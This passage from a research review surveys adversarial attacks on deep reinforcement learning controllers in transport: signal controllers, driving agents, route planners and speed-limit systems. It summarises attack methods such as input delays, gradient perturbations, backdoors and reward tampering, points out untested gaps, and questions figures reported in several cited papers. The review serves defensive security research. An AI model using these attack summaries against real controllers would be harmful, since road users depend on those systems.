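The transformer-type victim is POMO, a routing solver whose network uses attention, which lets it weigh every part of its input against every other. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (2021), the first version of the paper by Qu, Tang and Ma, cites a signal controller built on a graph network, which passes information along the links of a network. No study in the table clearly attacks this kind of controller.

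Distributional algorithms learn the range of possible returns instead of only the average. The van study included one, but only as the attacker's surrogate. None of the studies included model-based learners, which build a model of how their surroundings change, or offline learners, which train only on recorded data.

### The inputs

Of the 27 studies with an identified input, 17 attack a controller that uses a state vector and seven attack one that uses images. Three studies fall into both groups. Four involve V2I reports, and two change the customers on a route planner's map.

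None of the attacked agents takes raw LiDAR data as input. Xiong and Chang describe their delay attack as suitable for LiDAR and for the car's internal signals, but they tested it only on camera images and numerical inputs. They cite DejaVu, a study in which delaying one frame cut the accuracy of a camera-and-LiDAR object detector by 88.5 per cent. DejaVu did not measure how a car would then behave.

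Time-series inputs have not been tested either. If a charging scheduler received a day of electricity prices, for example, an attacker could shift the cheap hours without adding an implausible price. In the closest result, a sequence of moves triggered Yu and Liu's backdoor.

Xiong and Chang also attacked a driving system they call "VLM-based", meaning it builds on a model trained on both images and text. Delaying only its images raised its collision rate from 2 to 62 per cent, while random delays and PGD perturbations left the rate at 0 to 2 per cent.

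The 62 per cent figure would be the most alarming for any recent kind of driving model, but the numbers reported with it are inconsistent. The paper allows at most 30 attacks per episode and reports an average of 30.00 for one of the random attacks, with a variance of 0.31. If the average equals the maximum, the variance must be almost zero. The variances for all four attacks also nearly match those in the separate PPO test, so someone may have copied them across by mistake. Until somebody repeats the experiment, the figure is best treated as a reason to test such models.

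### What the surveys count

*Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) is the survey closest to this subject. Its latest version covers 86 studies of attacks and defences, although its introduction still gives the count as "more than 50" in one place and "over 80" in another. Thirteen of the attack studies involve driving or related traffic tasks.

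Seven of those 13 are in the table above and five are not. Adding the five would bring the total to 40. One of them reroutes a car by falsifying its rewards, two alter sensor input so that a car leaves its lane, one paints patterns on the road, and one makes cooperating cars collide or slow down.

The thirteenth appears to be Yoon and colleagues' attack on a drone, which does not meet the inclusion rule because DRL controlled the attack, not the drone.

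Demontis and colleagues sort the victims' algorithms, without naming them, into on-policy learners, which learn from their own current behaviour, and off-policy learners, which can reuse older experience. DQN, DDPG and SAC are all off-policy, so readers can't tell from the survey which of these three algorithms researchers have tested. The survey also leaves out the van, most of the signal studies and the lane-changing attack by Zhang, Azad and colleagues. Demontis and colleagues write that researchers had proposed only one defence tailored to automated driving, but Ferdowsi and colleagues had published one in 2018 and several more appeared in 2025.

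The other surveys are broader and say less about transport:

- Ilahi and colleagues, whose survey came out in a journal in April 2022, name traffic control and autonomous vehicles among the systems at risk. Their reference list includes the van study and Pan and colleagues' attack on driving. Most of the studies in the table are too recent for it.
- Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, cover attacks on trained controllers and the use of such attacks in training. They leave out reward tampering because a controller no longer uses its reward once training is over. That excludes the Duckietown reward attack and would also exclude an attack on a signal that keeps learning on the street. An automated car changing lanes serves as an example of how an attacker can alter the traffic around a victim.
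- Standen and colleagues (2025) deal with multi-agent learning. Demontis and colleagues describe their subject as a narrow part of that field.
- Wu and colleagues review work from 2021 to 2025, a period that starts just after the van study and the first traffic backdoor. They also say that they know of no earlier comprehensive review of attacks and adversarial training for DRL, although Schott and colleagues had published one on exactly that subject.

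None of these surveys would give a city or a fleet operator a reliable list of attacks on its type of controller. A search for "autonomous driving" misses studies of traffic signals and powertrains, and the general surveys group attacks by method rather than by controller.

### Which empty cells are gaps

An empty cell matters only if someone uses, or is likely to use, that kind of controller. For example, a missing test of camera attacks on powertrain controllers doesn't matter if those controllers have no cameras. The table sorts the main empty cells on that basis.

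| Tested elsewhere but not in transport | Apparently tested nowhere | Transport rarely uses it |
|---|---|---|
| DRL charging schedulers (tested on a home battery) | DRL speed limits | Camera images in powertrain control |
| Controllers trained only on recorded data | DRL ride-hailing dispatch | Distributional algorithms |
| | DRL drivers that use raw LiDAR | Model-based learners |
| | Attacks that slow the controller's computation | |

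Only the first two columns are gaps in testing. For offline learners, Demontis and colleagues list two attack studies outside driving. They also say that nobody has shown an attack that slows down the computation in reinforcement learning, although such attacks exist for other neural networks. The delayed inputs in CARLA are the nearest equivalent, because a car that decides too late also acts on old information.

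Model-based learners could move to the first column, since the method is improving and attacks on it now exist. Demontis and colleagues explain that designers of highly automated cars usually avoid these learners because traffic is hard to model. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, an agent that keeps a running internal picture of its surroundings and learns to predict how that picture will change. A false image alters the picture only partly, so the effects of attacks that treat each frame separately tend to fade.

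To get round this, Wang and colleagues first collected many perturbations that lowered the agent's own estimate of its future reward. They found that these were largely combinations of a few patterns, and kept 32 of them. During the attack they adjusted only the strength of each pattern, gradually from frame to frame. In a simulated walking task, this reduced the reward by 26 per cent. A single fixed pattern, the same on every frame, reduced it by 23 per cent, so an attacker might not need the more complicated method. A car with this kind of memory would need its own tests, because it would be unsafe to assume that memory protects it.

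The attacker at the Cologne junction trained her surrogate by watching the controller and copying it, so this kind of copying has been done, although Demontis and colleagues list only one study of it.

The most urgent gap is the lack of attack tests on the speed-limit controllers on Interstate 24, which already affect drivers. These controllers use multi-agent PPO with a state vector. Researchers have attacked both the algorithm and this type of input, but in other tasks, so counting studies by algorithm or by input would not show that this combination is untested. Ride-hailing dispatch is the next most urgent, since it is already in commercial use.

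Charging schedulers are also worth testing because they are mostly still proposals, so the results could change their design before anyone installs them. Testing attacks on raw LiDAR input seems less urgent, at least until there is evidence that a DRL driver on public roads depends on it.

### Has anyone compared algorithms fairly?

To find out which algorithm is the most robust, researchers have to attack several under equal conditions, because a count of attacks doesn't measure robustness. No study in the table quite makes such a comparison.

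Mohan and colleagues come closest in method. They attacked each driver with FGSM, PGD and JSMA at budgets from 0 to 0.05, using three random seeds and 40 episodes for each combination of seed and budget. Their score is

score = area under the curve of reward against ε / the same area without an attack

A score of 1 means that the attack did no damage. These are the results for motorway driving without a defence.

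| | DQN | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.002 |
| PGD | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.004 |
| JSMA | 1.001 | 1.000 | 1.003 |
| Best average reward in training | 19.1 | 28.1 | 163.5 |

All three drivers are robust by these figures, and PPO is perfectly so, but the simplest explanation for PPO's result is that this driver does the same thing regardless of its readings. It also scored exactly 1.000 with every defence switched on, including two that cut SAC's score to less than a third.

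The attack budgets also differ. Mohan and colleagues limit the change to each input separately for agents with discrete actions, such as the DQN, and the total length of the change for agents with continuous actions, such as SAC. With 25 inputs, changing each by ε gives a total length of √25 × ε = 5ε, so the attacker could make changes up to five times as long against the DQN as against SAC. The gap in training rewards also suggests that the agents did not perform the task equally well.

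Two DQNs can differ more in their vulnerability to an attack than two different algorithms do. In the 2025 filter study by Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, FGSM cut the reward of a DQN with 25 inputs by 81 per cent. In *RoAd-RL*, which used the same simulator, FGSM cut the DQN's reward by about 3 per cent on average. The earlier study may have used a larger perturbation budget, or its DQN may have relied more on its inputs.

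Xiong and Chang compare three drivers in one CARLA town. The figures are collision rates.

| | PPO | SAC | DARRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Learned delay attack | 35.6% | 18.2% | 18.6% |
| PGD, with learned timing | 16.8% | 16.8% | 32.2% |

PPO performs worst against delays and DARRL performs worst against PGD, so a ranking based on one attack would be wrong for the other. The algorithms also weren't compared on equal terms, because PPO trained for 440,000 steps and SAC for 235,000, and PPO crashed more often even before the attacks.

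DARRL's result is especially odd because DARRL is designed to make drivers robust to false readings. According to the paper, every victim was trained on clean observations. If that includes DARRL, it was trained without the step that was supposed to protect it. Three of the rates (18.2, 18.6 and 32.2 per cent) also can't come from the 250 episodes that the paper describes, because every rate would then be a multiple of 0.4 percentage points.

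The best evidence that PPO and SAC respond differently to attacks comes from the left-turn tests by Fan, Wei and colleagues. The smallest attack in those tests made PPO fail most turns but barely affected SAC. PPO did better than SAC in the home battery tests, but the two controllers there also differed in their type of action.

To separate the effects of algorithm and action type, researchers could compare DQN with a PPO controller that uses discrete actions, and compare SAC and DDPG with a PPO controller that uses continuous actions. All the controllers would need the same inputs and reward, and would be trained until they drive equally well. Researchers would also need several copies of each, because a small difference between two algorithms could be due to chance. Saleh and colleagues report that the damage varied even among PPO controllers that differed only in their random seed.
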